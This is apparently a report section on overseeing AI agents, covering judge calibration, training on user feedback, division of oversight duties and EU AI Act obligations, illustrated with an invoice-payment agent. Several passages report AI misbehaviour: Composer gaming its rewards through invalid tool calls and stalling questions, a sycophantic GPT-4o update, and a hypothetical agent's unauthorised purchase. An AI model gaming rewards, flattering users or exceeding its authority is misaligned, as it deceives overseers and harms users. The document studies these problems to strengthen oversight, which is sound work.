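A judge can score thousands of test runs that no clerk has time to read, but someone first has to compare its scores with careful human ones. Nosov and colleagues had experts score each of the 50 programs from 1 to 3 and explain why. The judges scored too high, and the worst was off by 0.68 points on average.

The researchers divided the programs into four groups, calibrated the judges on three and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. Errors fell by 74% to 89% for three of the nine judges and did not change reliably for the other six. The judge that scored how well the programs explored their data may have become slightly worse. Human graders also disagreed most on this criterion.

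Simple agreement between a judge and a person can be as misleading as an approval rate, since a judge that passes everything would agree with a perfect reviewer on 98% of the manufacturer's payments. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that passes everything, both kinds of agreement are 98%, so *κ* is zero. Perfect agreement gives 1.

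Small changes to a language model judge's instructions, or examples of human labels, can bring its judgments closer to people's. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a judge of suggestions for improving user interfaces had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence that told it to be conservative raised its agreement with people (*κ*) from 0.40 to 0.48. A newer model reached 0.59, while human experts agreed with each other at 0.72. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) instead showed judges how people had labelled other responses to the same request, which raised *κ* from 0.45 to 0.59 for spotting leaks of private information and from 0.29 to 0.47 for spotting omissions.

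The result also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in 51%. A manufacturer whose clerks disagree about surcharges should settle its surcharge policy before calibrating a judge.

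*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites practical guidance that recommends having the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts and checking them against human labels not used to calibrate it. This check measures the judge's accuracy separately on good work and bad work. From these figures, the manufacturer could work out the judge's false rejection rate and detection rate. The human labels need to come from careful checks, because a judge calibrated on the clerk's everyday approvals would learn to pass the errors the clerk misses.

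### Training the model

Training on a correction changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can also affect unrelated work. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit can be used for training in three ways. The edited text is an example to copy, and it also shows a preference, since the user chose it over the original. Training can also try to reduce the amount of editing.

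They tested the first two on a small model that wrote summaries for simulated users with particular tastes. Some users corrected everything they disliked, and others only part of it. The table shows how much editing the trained model's summaries still needed, relative to their length, so lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Trained on full edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
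| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying the edited text hardly helped when the edits were partial, because the text still contained faults. The manufacturer would have this problem if its clerk corrected the amount but left a wrong account code. Combining the methods worked best for summaries, but preference training alone worked better for emails. Language models simulated the users, and real people's edits would be less regular.

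Zavattari and colleagues trained on corrections to an agent's actions. Their rule-based supervisor marked each needless question as an error and supplied the right action. On 60 cases, an independent annotator who had not seen the supervisor's verdicts agreed closely with them (*κ* = 0.90). The training data also included cases in which the agent had behaved well, so that it would keep asking questions when it needed to.

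Models given ordinary training on this data passed the researchers' tests in nine of 13 runs across five model families. To pass, a model had to cut interventions by at least half and drop no more than ten of about 100 questions that it should have asked, among other conditions. In the four failed runs, the model dropped too many of these questions. One model also began to repeat questions that the user had already answered.

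The researchers also tried changing only the layers of the model that seemed to control the decision to ask. This succeeded in all three runs on one model, but in only one of ten runs on the others, and some of them almost stopped asking questions. Neither of the two rules the researchers had written in advance predicted which models would respond well. A firm should therefore test the behaviour it wants to keep as thoroughly as the behaviour it wants to change.

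The researchers also used the intervention labels without changing the model's weights. They found an internal signal linked to the model's decision to ask a question, and shifted it only when another signal indicated that the request was clear. In three sets of 200 tasks with one model, this cut failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and removed few legitimate questions. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model usually doesn't have.

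Some companies continuously train their models on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a programming tool company, can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, and each version must pass a set of tests before release. In an A/B test, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

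Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Similarly, a manufacturer that penalised its agent only for wrong payments could end up with an agent that sends every difficult invoice back to the clerk.

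Cursor has since added more precise feedback. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a written hint at that point, such as a list of the real tools, and adjusts the model's behaviour for that turn only. A single score for a run with hundreds of tool calls would barely reflect the mistake.

### When training rewards approval

Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make weak supervision worse. A tired reviewer approves quickly, perhaps because the agent's explanation reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a success and trains on it. The next version produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, so reviewers examine them even less and their approvals become less informative. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever training rewards approval and reviewers approve work without checking it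 carefully.

A small effect might be enough to create this loop. In the assumed figures above, reviewers approve 97.2% of safe actions and 86.4% of unsafe ones, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. If a confident summary raised approval of unsafe actions by more than that, training on approvals would favour a confidently presented unsafe action over a plainly described safe one. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential and do not measure it. They suggest watching for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

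In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that user ratings may have pushed in the wrong direction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

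Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that ratings can favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate their effect.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

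### Checks on the feedback

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the answers. A firm needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's immediate reaction. Mitchell and colleagues would allow training on preferences only if someone checks the approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

The manufacturer could use the same random audits of approved payments that check its seeded errors, but the sample has to be fairly large. If an auditor checks 150 approved payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% (the 95% upper confidence limit), which is no better than the rate before review. Combining several months of results would narrow that range, and the audited payments would make much better training examples than ordinary approvals.

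Requiring a second signal can also help. When Airbnb trained its model on strong preferences between drafts, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, the helpfulness score was lower, at 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

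Waiting for later outcomes has a similar purpose. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The manufacturer could leave an approved payment out of its training data until it has reconciled the supplier's account. That would delay learning by up to a month, but a workflow with a few hundred invoices a month would gain little from a five-hour cycle like Cursor's.

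Held-out tests need to cover the unwanted behaviour that the feedback might encourage. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. For an agent that learns from a clerk's approvals, a useful test would check whether, after training, its requests still mention missing evidence, such as the buyer's agreement.

A staged release limits the damage from problems the tests miss, provided the firm decides beforehand what would make it stop the release. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully restore its old model. Restoring the old version of the invoice agent would not recover payments the new version had already sent, so the manufacturer should start the new version with a few suppliers and small amounts.

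## Who builds the oversight: platform provider, application developer or deploying organisation

Somebody has to build and maintain each of these parts, from the approval gate to the staged release. The manufacturer may have bought its invoice agent from a software company, which built it on another company's framework. If the agent overpays a supplier by $500, each of the three companies can name something that another could have done to prevent it.

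*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an early example of this problem. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have not given an unreliable system access to the credit card, and the airline could have required a person's consent.

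Shavit and colleagues argued that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. They did not settle who that should be, and thought it might depend on the setting. If an agent makes medical diagnoses, the doctor might bear more of the responsibility when a hospital uses it, and the app's developer might bear more when patients use it at home.

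For each part of the supervision, it helps to ask what each party can know, change and afford, and what it gains or loses by doing the work well.

### The platform provider

The case for having the platform provider build the oversight is largely that it can spread the cost over more customers. In an invented example, a manufacturer pays 300 invoices a month, of which six are wrong and lose it $500 each. A control that stops 60% of wrong payments would save it $21,600 a year, which is too little to justify spending $200,000 to build the control alone. A software company with 200 such customers could build it for $1,000 per customer, and a platform with 10,000 could build it for $20 per customer.

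A platform provider can also spread the cost of testing across its customers. Before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it paid for the experiment with 1,053 testers and hired outside firms to attack the system, which an accounts department could not do for its own agent.

But a platform provider can build only what makes sense for all its customers. It can make a payment wait for approval, but it doesn't know that a particular buyer never accepts surcharges. It may not even know whether anyone reviewed the payment. LangChain's framework can run on a developer's own servers, where LangChain can't see what happens. Anthropic receives its models' tool calls, but it could only estimate how often a person was involved.

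Platform providers influence oversight most by setting the defaults. Singapore's IMDA describes the defaults of CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking for permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a command looks suspicious, even when the command fits a pattern the programmer has approved.

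When an agent ships with permissive default settings, every organisation that deploys it has to tighten them, though its makers could have done so once for everyone. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run through chat apps, launched with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations to tighten its settings, give it its own credentials and keep it away from financial transactions.

Platform providers have mixed incentives. A provider loses customers if its agents destroy their data, but frequent pauses make its product less attractive, and a provider that charges by usage earns more when agents run for longer. Anthropic promoted auto mode partly by reporting that Team and Enterprise users who had adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes, though these users may have been more productive to begin with. The results of Anthropic's safety tests also favour the change, but Anthropic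 was testing its own product, so independent replication would be useful.

### The application developer

The developer knows which actions matter in a particular workflow. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent to handle its own computer-support requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

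An outside platform provider could not have sorted these requests, because the right answer depends on what each change does inside Dayos. But Dayos was the platform provider, the developer and the deploying organisation at once. A company that sells one invoice agent to 200 manufacturers has to either guess how to handle surcharges or ask each manufacturer.

The developer also controls the approval screen, the deadline, and what happens when nobody answers. It sees failures across many customers, so it can tell reviewers what to look for. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, requires a person's approval at shortlisting and at the final choice. It also trains its customers' recruiters to recognise candidates its agents may misjudge, such as those with unusual careers.

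But the developer is selling saved labour, and an agent that stops at every surcharge looks worse in a sales demonstration than one that pays. The customer also bears the $500 loss unless the contract has different terms.

### The deploying organisation

Only the deploying organisation can decide how many payments a clerk reviews in a day, and whether the clerk's manager accepts a refusal to approve one. Mitchell and colleagues agree that supervision needs better explanations and logs, but argue that no interface can fully fix the fatigue of long sessions or give reviewers the skills the job requires. They therefore want developers to build the screens and checks, and deploying organisations to provide training, rotation and practice without AI.

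The manufacturer also has the best information about results, because it can find wrong payments when it reconciles its suppliers' accounts and can plant errors to test its clerks. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures can show that a clerk approves everything in two seconds, but they don't measure how many errors a clerk catches.

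The manufacturer usually can't see inside a product it has bought. IMDA advises asking the vendor for records of tool calls, a separate identity for each agent, and access keys with narrow permissions. If the vendor can't supply them, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, limits the agents in software it buys by default. It confines them to that software's own system, because vendors may not have tested them across several systems. This works even if MSD knows little about how an agent reaches its decisions, and a small manufacturer could do something similar by not giving the agent access to its bank account.

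Cost is a bigger obstacle. According to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, most deploying organisations can't afford comprehensive tests of agents that take many steps. The manufacturer also can't spread the cost of its clerk's time over other firms.

The deploying organisation has a strong incentive to catch errors in invoices, because it loses the money. The incentive is weaker when somebody else bears the harm. An employer whose agent wrongly rejects a job applicant may never find out, and may lose nothing if it hires another good candidate. Rules from outside the organisation are more important in such cases.

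Responsibility can also become unclear inside a firm. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore divides it for an agent that drafts internal reports. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate and whether suitable oversight exists. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and subject experts check each draft before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who keeps finding the same fault then knows which team to tell.

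### What is left to the user

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now carry nearly all the oversight, because industry guidelines and messages in AI products tell people to review, audit and double-check, but the products offer almost nothing to help them do it. In their account, Anthropic relies on users to give directions at the start and on agents to ask for help later. Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division discuss the reviewer's role without considering how people behave over long sessions.

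The reviewer is badly placed to carry most of the responsibility for oversight. A clerk approving payments knows only what the screen shows, can refuse only one payment at a time, and may have a minute for each. How much falls to the reviewer depends on the setting. A programmer using a coding agent alone is both the reviewer and the deploying organisation, so must do whatever the platform leaves undone. In a firm, the employer could take on much of that work, and is partly responsible if a clerk has too many requests to review.

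Providers' terms generally place duties on the customer, which may be a person or a firm. OpenAI's August 2023 business terms made customers solely responsible for evaluating the model's output, including by human review where appropriate. On a help page for companies launching products, Anthropic calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes its commercial partners as a second line of defence. Auto mode moves some of the work back to the platform, because the classifier judges actions that users used to approve. Responsibility for working hours and training hasn't moved to the platform, which can't control them.

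### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, published a detailed division of duties in May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is based on the rule that each component of a system should have exactly one accountable party. The accountable party answers for the result, while the responsible party does the work.

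For example, an attacker might trick a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's maker is responsible for documenting the model's known weaknesses, and the cloud platform provider for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can read, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data correctly. With responsibilities divided this way, investigators can look for the control that failed.

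CoSAI gives the agent platform primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and the developer a supporting role. This makes sense for the gate itself, because the platform's software runs the tool call. CoSAI also makes the developer accountable for the safety of the whole application, so it makes sense for the developer to choose which tools must pass through the gate.

Duties shift as agents become more autonomous, on a scale from L0 to L5:

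| Level | What the person does | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Does the task or starts each action | User or deploying organisation |
| L2–L3 | Approves plans or actively monitors | Application developer |
| L4–L5 | Handles exceptions or reviews afterwards | Agent platform and application developer together |

At L4 and L5, the deploying organisation is still responsible for the agent's limits, escalation and people's ability to intervene. At L5, CoSAI advises the organisation to get contract terms that make the platform provider accountable for the agent's decisions.

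The direction of the shift makes sense, because a person who starts every action can prevent more than one who reads a report afterwards. The shift would also discourage platforms from increasing autonomy carelessly if accountability had consequences, but CoSAI specifies none and leaves them to law and contracts. The shared accountability at L4 and L5 also conflicts with the rule of one accountable party, unless someone divides the agent's behaviour into smaller components.

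The framework is less clear about who builds the override mechanisms. One passage requires application developers to build them and makes deploying organisations responsible for override policies and training. A later table, about platforms such as LangChain's and CrewAI's, has the platform provider supply the mechanisms and its customer set the policies. A developer who read only the table and a provider that read only the earlier passage could each leave the mechanisms to the other.

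Both passages are partly right, because an override has several parts. LangChain supplies the pause and the saved state, but the developer has to connect them to the payment tool and send the clerk a notification. The manufacturer has to make sure that someone is there to answer. CoSAI could resolve the conflict in its next version by treating these as three components, each with its own accountable party.

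CoSAI also says organisations should test overrides quarterly for agents at L2 and L3, and test the emergency stop monthly or after each deployment for agents at L4 and L5. These tests are useful, but they show only that the agent stops when a person presses the button. Organisations need seeded errors or audits to find out whether the clerk would notice a reason to press it.

### Singapore's version

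In 2023, Shavit and colleagues distinguished between the model developer, the system deployer and the user. "System deployer" covered both the company that supplies an agent platform and the company that builds an application on it. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI and the app's developer shared the role, but the paper did not specify how they should divide its duties.

IMDA separated platform providers from application developers in version 1.5 of its framework, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It published that version on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework also lists model developers, tool suppliers, deploying organisations and end users.

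CoSAI moves accountability to the platform as agents gain autonomy, but IMDA holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. IMDA tells these organisations to settle in their contracts who must do what, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

This gives an injured outsider one clear party to hold responsible, and gives the buyer a reason to choose its vendors carefully. It works less well for a small manufacturer that must accept a vendor's standard contract. CoSAI's division is better for identifying what to repair, provided each party accepts its share. The manufacturer could use both, answering to its suppliers for every payment and using CoSAI's list to decide what to demand from its vendors.

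IMDA is more specific than CoSAI about the controls. It names payments as irreversible actions that may need approval, and recommends refusing an action by default if the reviewer is unreachable. It also prefers controls in the software to instructions in a prompt. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, goes further with its payroll agent. Each month, the deploying organisation's head of human resources issues a digital credential that sets the maximum total transfer and the employee records the agent can use. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits, even if nobody is watching.

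### Who sets the defaults

A platform provider can set a default for some customers and leave the choice to others, as Anthropic did with auto mode. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Users who had chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch, and pinned defaults did not change. Auto mode stayed optional at first for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud service, to give administrators time to review it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

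Administrators can set one default for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. They can also list actions that the classifier must never allow, even when an employee asks for them. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

The staged change gave the most notice to the firms most likely to have someone who could evaluate it, but an email helps only if the administrator acts on it. The change can also raise an agent's CoSAI level, since manual approval resembles L2 and auto mode is closer to L3 or L4. CoSAI recommends reviewing the level of more autonomous agents every quarter. Unless a change of default also triggers a review, an organisation could work for up to three months with an outdated division of duties.

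Strict defaults don't last if people find them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to skip some approvals, usually a very broad one. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

When so many people loosen the same control, the control is probably too demanding, rather than the users careless. The platform provider is the one who can redesign it, and also decides how far one click can loosen it. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let it run any program, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. A user with such a rule may therefore get more checking in auto mode than under supposedly manual approval.

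A deploying organisation can also use these figures. If half its programmers have written broad rules, its policy of human approval has little effect in practice, and its administrators should check the settings to find this out before there is an accident.

### What model providers require

Providers can also require human review through their terms of use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires it when Claude's output is used to give advice or make decisions about an individual in 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A person with suitable training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, must review the output "meaningfully" before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

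The current version took effect on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). An earlier update limited these requirements to consumer-facing output, which excluded dealings between businesses. In the current version, the requirements depend on whether the output concerns a particular individual.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, insurance and financial activities. The rule covers decisions and transactions that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI doesn't specify in the rule what qualifications or authority the reviewer must have.

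Paying the $4,800 invoice would probably fall outside both policies. Anthropic exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, and its financial category covers investment and tax advice. OpenAI's wording is broader, so it might cover a payment that a self-employed supplier depended on. If the manufacturer used the same agent to decide employees' pay, Anthropic would require a qualified reviewer, unless the agent was only applying a fixed formula or carrying out a decision someone had already made.

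These policies require human review where the deploying organisation has the least incentive to provide it, because the harm falls on an applicant, patient or borrower. They are less useful for deciding who must arrange the review. Anthropic's "users" include developers, businesses and their customers, so its policy doesn't settle whether the software company or the manufacturer must appoint the reviewer. It does make users responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy comply with the policy.

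Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access, but a provider that can't reliably tell whether a person was involved will find it even harder to tell whether the review was meaningful. Neither policy requires evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### A division of duties

The table shows a proposed division of oversight work for an invoice agent that the manufacturer has bought. It follows CoSAI's rule by naming one party for each task. "Internal audit" means people at the manufacturer who neither review payments nor manage those who do.

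| Part | Supplies | Configures | Operates | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools and accounts | Platform | Developer | Manufacturer | Internal audit |
| Approval gate and saved state | Platform | Developer | Developer | Internal audit |
| Rule for which payments wait | Developer | Manufacturer | Developer | Internal audit |
| Approval screen | Developer | Developer | Manufacturer | Internal audit |
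| Automated reviewer | Platform | Manufacturer | Platform | Outside tester |
| Stop button | Platform | Developer | Manufacturer | Internal audit |
| Reviewers' time, training and authority | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Internal audit |
| Record of actions and approvals | Platform | Developer | Developer | Internal audit |
| Seeded errors | Developer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Internal audit |
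| Corrections, tests and releases | Developer | Developer | Developer | Internal audit |

The manufacturer configures the payment rule because it knows its own losses and its clerks' capacity. The developer supplies the seeded errors because it can keep the planted payments from reaching the bank. An outside tester checks the automated reviewer because the manufacturer lacks the means to test it and the platform provider has an interest in the result.

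If the manufacturer's own programmers write the agent, the manufacturer also takes on the developer's tasks. A self-employed consultant would have nobody to do internal audits, so more of the protection would have to come from the platform's defaults.

### Who could have stopped the payment

Suppose the agent pays the supplier $4,800 when the buyer has agreed to only $4,300. The party best placed to prevent this depends on how it happened:

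| What went wrong | Best placed to prevent it | Who else could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool was missing from the approval policy, so the call ran freely | Developer, by listing the tool and testing the gate | Platform, by making unlisted tools wait |
| The clerk saw the payment but not the order | Developer, by showing both amounts | Manufacturer, by testing the screen with planted errors |
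| The clerk had 1,000 requests and five hours | Manufacturer, by adding staff or raising the limit for review | Developer, by putting risky payments first |
| The clerk objected, but a manager wanted the invoice paid | Manufacturer, by giving the clerk authority to refuse | Developer, by requiring a second approval to overrule a refusal |
| An earlier click had approved the payment tool for the rest of the run | Developer, by removing that option for payments | Platform, by limiting such approvals to harmless tools |
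| A new platform default let the payment through | Platform, by leaving existing settings alone | Manufacturer, by pinning its settings |

In the second and third cases, the clerk made the last human decision but wasn't the party best placed to prevent the error. If the screen shows both amounts, the clerk has enough time and authority, and the wrong payment still goes out, it is fair to ask what the clerk missed. Even then, one such error is weak evidence that the clerk was careless, since careful people also miss some errors.

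Several failures can also occur together. A hurried clerk with a poor screen might have caught the $500 with either more time or a better screen. The developer and the manufacturer could then each say truthfully that the other's precaution would have been enough. Both should still fix their part, because the next invoice may be harder to judge and one fix may not be enough.

A contract can settle some of this in advance. The manufacturer could ask for notice before any default setting changes, access to the record of tool calls, and the results of each override test. It could also ask the developer to cover payments that bypass the gate, because the manufacturer cannot stop those. If the developer refuses, the manufacturer can still let the agent prepare payments without giving it the bank credentials.

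## What the law requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes human oversight duties on firms whether or not they agree to them, unlike contracts and voluntary frameworks. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are mostly systems intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that is a safety component of a regulated product.

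As of December 2026, these duties have not taken effect. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties will apply to a system already in use on the start date only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

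### Provider and deployer

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. For a product built on somebody else's model, that is normally the application developer, not the platform provider. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that one company can be both.

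| Party | Usual role in the Act | Main duty on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Platform provider | Supplier of a model or component | Give the provider information, technical access and help |
| Application developer | Provider | Make the system possible to oversee |
| Deploying organisation | Deployer | Appoint capable people and monitor the system |
| Reviewer | Person assigned to oversight | None separate from the employer's |

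*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the parties more finely for systems built on general models, into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A software company that retrains a model before building on it would be both a fine-tuner and an integrator.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a high-risk system to have a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An approval gate would be a measure of the first kind, and a limit on how many cases one person reviews in a day would be one of the second. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

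- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a person on the loop could be enough for some systems. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

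The Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but Article 14 sets no minimum rate for detecting errors. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but even doctors with 20 hours of training on language models did worse when the advice was wrong. A provider that had tested its screen with deliberately planted errors would find it much easier to show that oversight is effective.

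The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

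"Support" should include time. Even a well-trained reviewer has too little support if given five hours to review 1,000 cases. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff but requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider that knows reviewers catch fewer errors after 50 cases could therefore write a limit into those instructions, and the deployer would have to follow it.

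It is uncertain how strictly regulators will interpret these words. The Digital Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on Articles 14, 25 and 26, among others. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14.

### When a party becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which this happens:

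- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. If the manufacturer subscribes to a general assistant for drafting letters and a manager starts using it to sort job applications, the manufacturer may then have all of a provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14.

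The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The manufacturer should check for such a restriction before it changes the system's purpose, because it may be unable to comply without the documents.

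The provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model, tools or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendments added breaches of this duty, and of the duty to help a new provider, to the offences punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. An application developer that takes its approval gate from an open-source framework may therefore find that nobody is obliged to explain how the gate fails. The developer would have to run its own tests, for example to see whether a rule that changes while the workflow is paused can override a rejection.

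A platform can also be the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies both allow some use in employment if a person reviews the output. Read literally, the draft could make a general assistant sold on such terms high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the May 2026 text was a draft for consultation.

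### Workflows outside these duties

Paying suppliers is not among the uses in Annex III, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would normally fall outside Articles 14 and 26. Most agents that write ordinary software or answer questions about deliveries would too. The purpose matters more than the technology, and small differences in purpose can change whether a system counts as high-risk. In the European Commission's draft examples, a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while one that schedules their interviews is exempt because the task is narrow and procedural.

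Having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The ranking tool in the Commission's draft is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a main input to their decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the draft as saying that human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it can't change a system's purpose.

Using AI to supervise reviewers could be high-risk even when the work they review is not. One of the Commission's examples is a law firm's system that allocates cases to lawyers by scoring how quickly they finish work and answer email. It would look similar if the manufacturer used AI to score its clerks on seeded errors and assign the large payments to the best ones for review. A spreadsheet that counts missed errors would probably not be high-risk, because ordinary calculation falls outside the Act's definition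 of AI.

The amended Article 4 does apply to the invoice agent. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate it. This is weaker than the original Act, which required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and it does not address a reviewer's time or authority.

### When a person's approval counts

Under data protection law, by contrast, human involvement can determine whether a rule applies at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a job can. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under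 the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decision-making, last revised in 2018, that the person's review must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an organisation's staff routinely apply the machine's result with no actual influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

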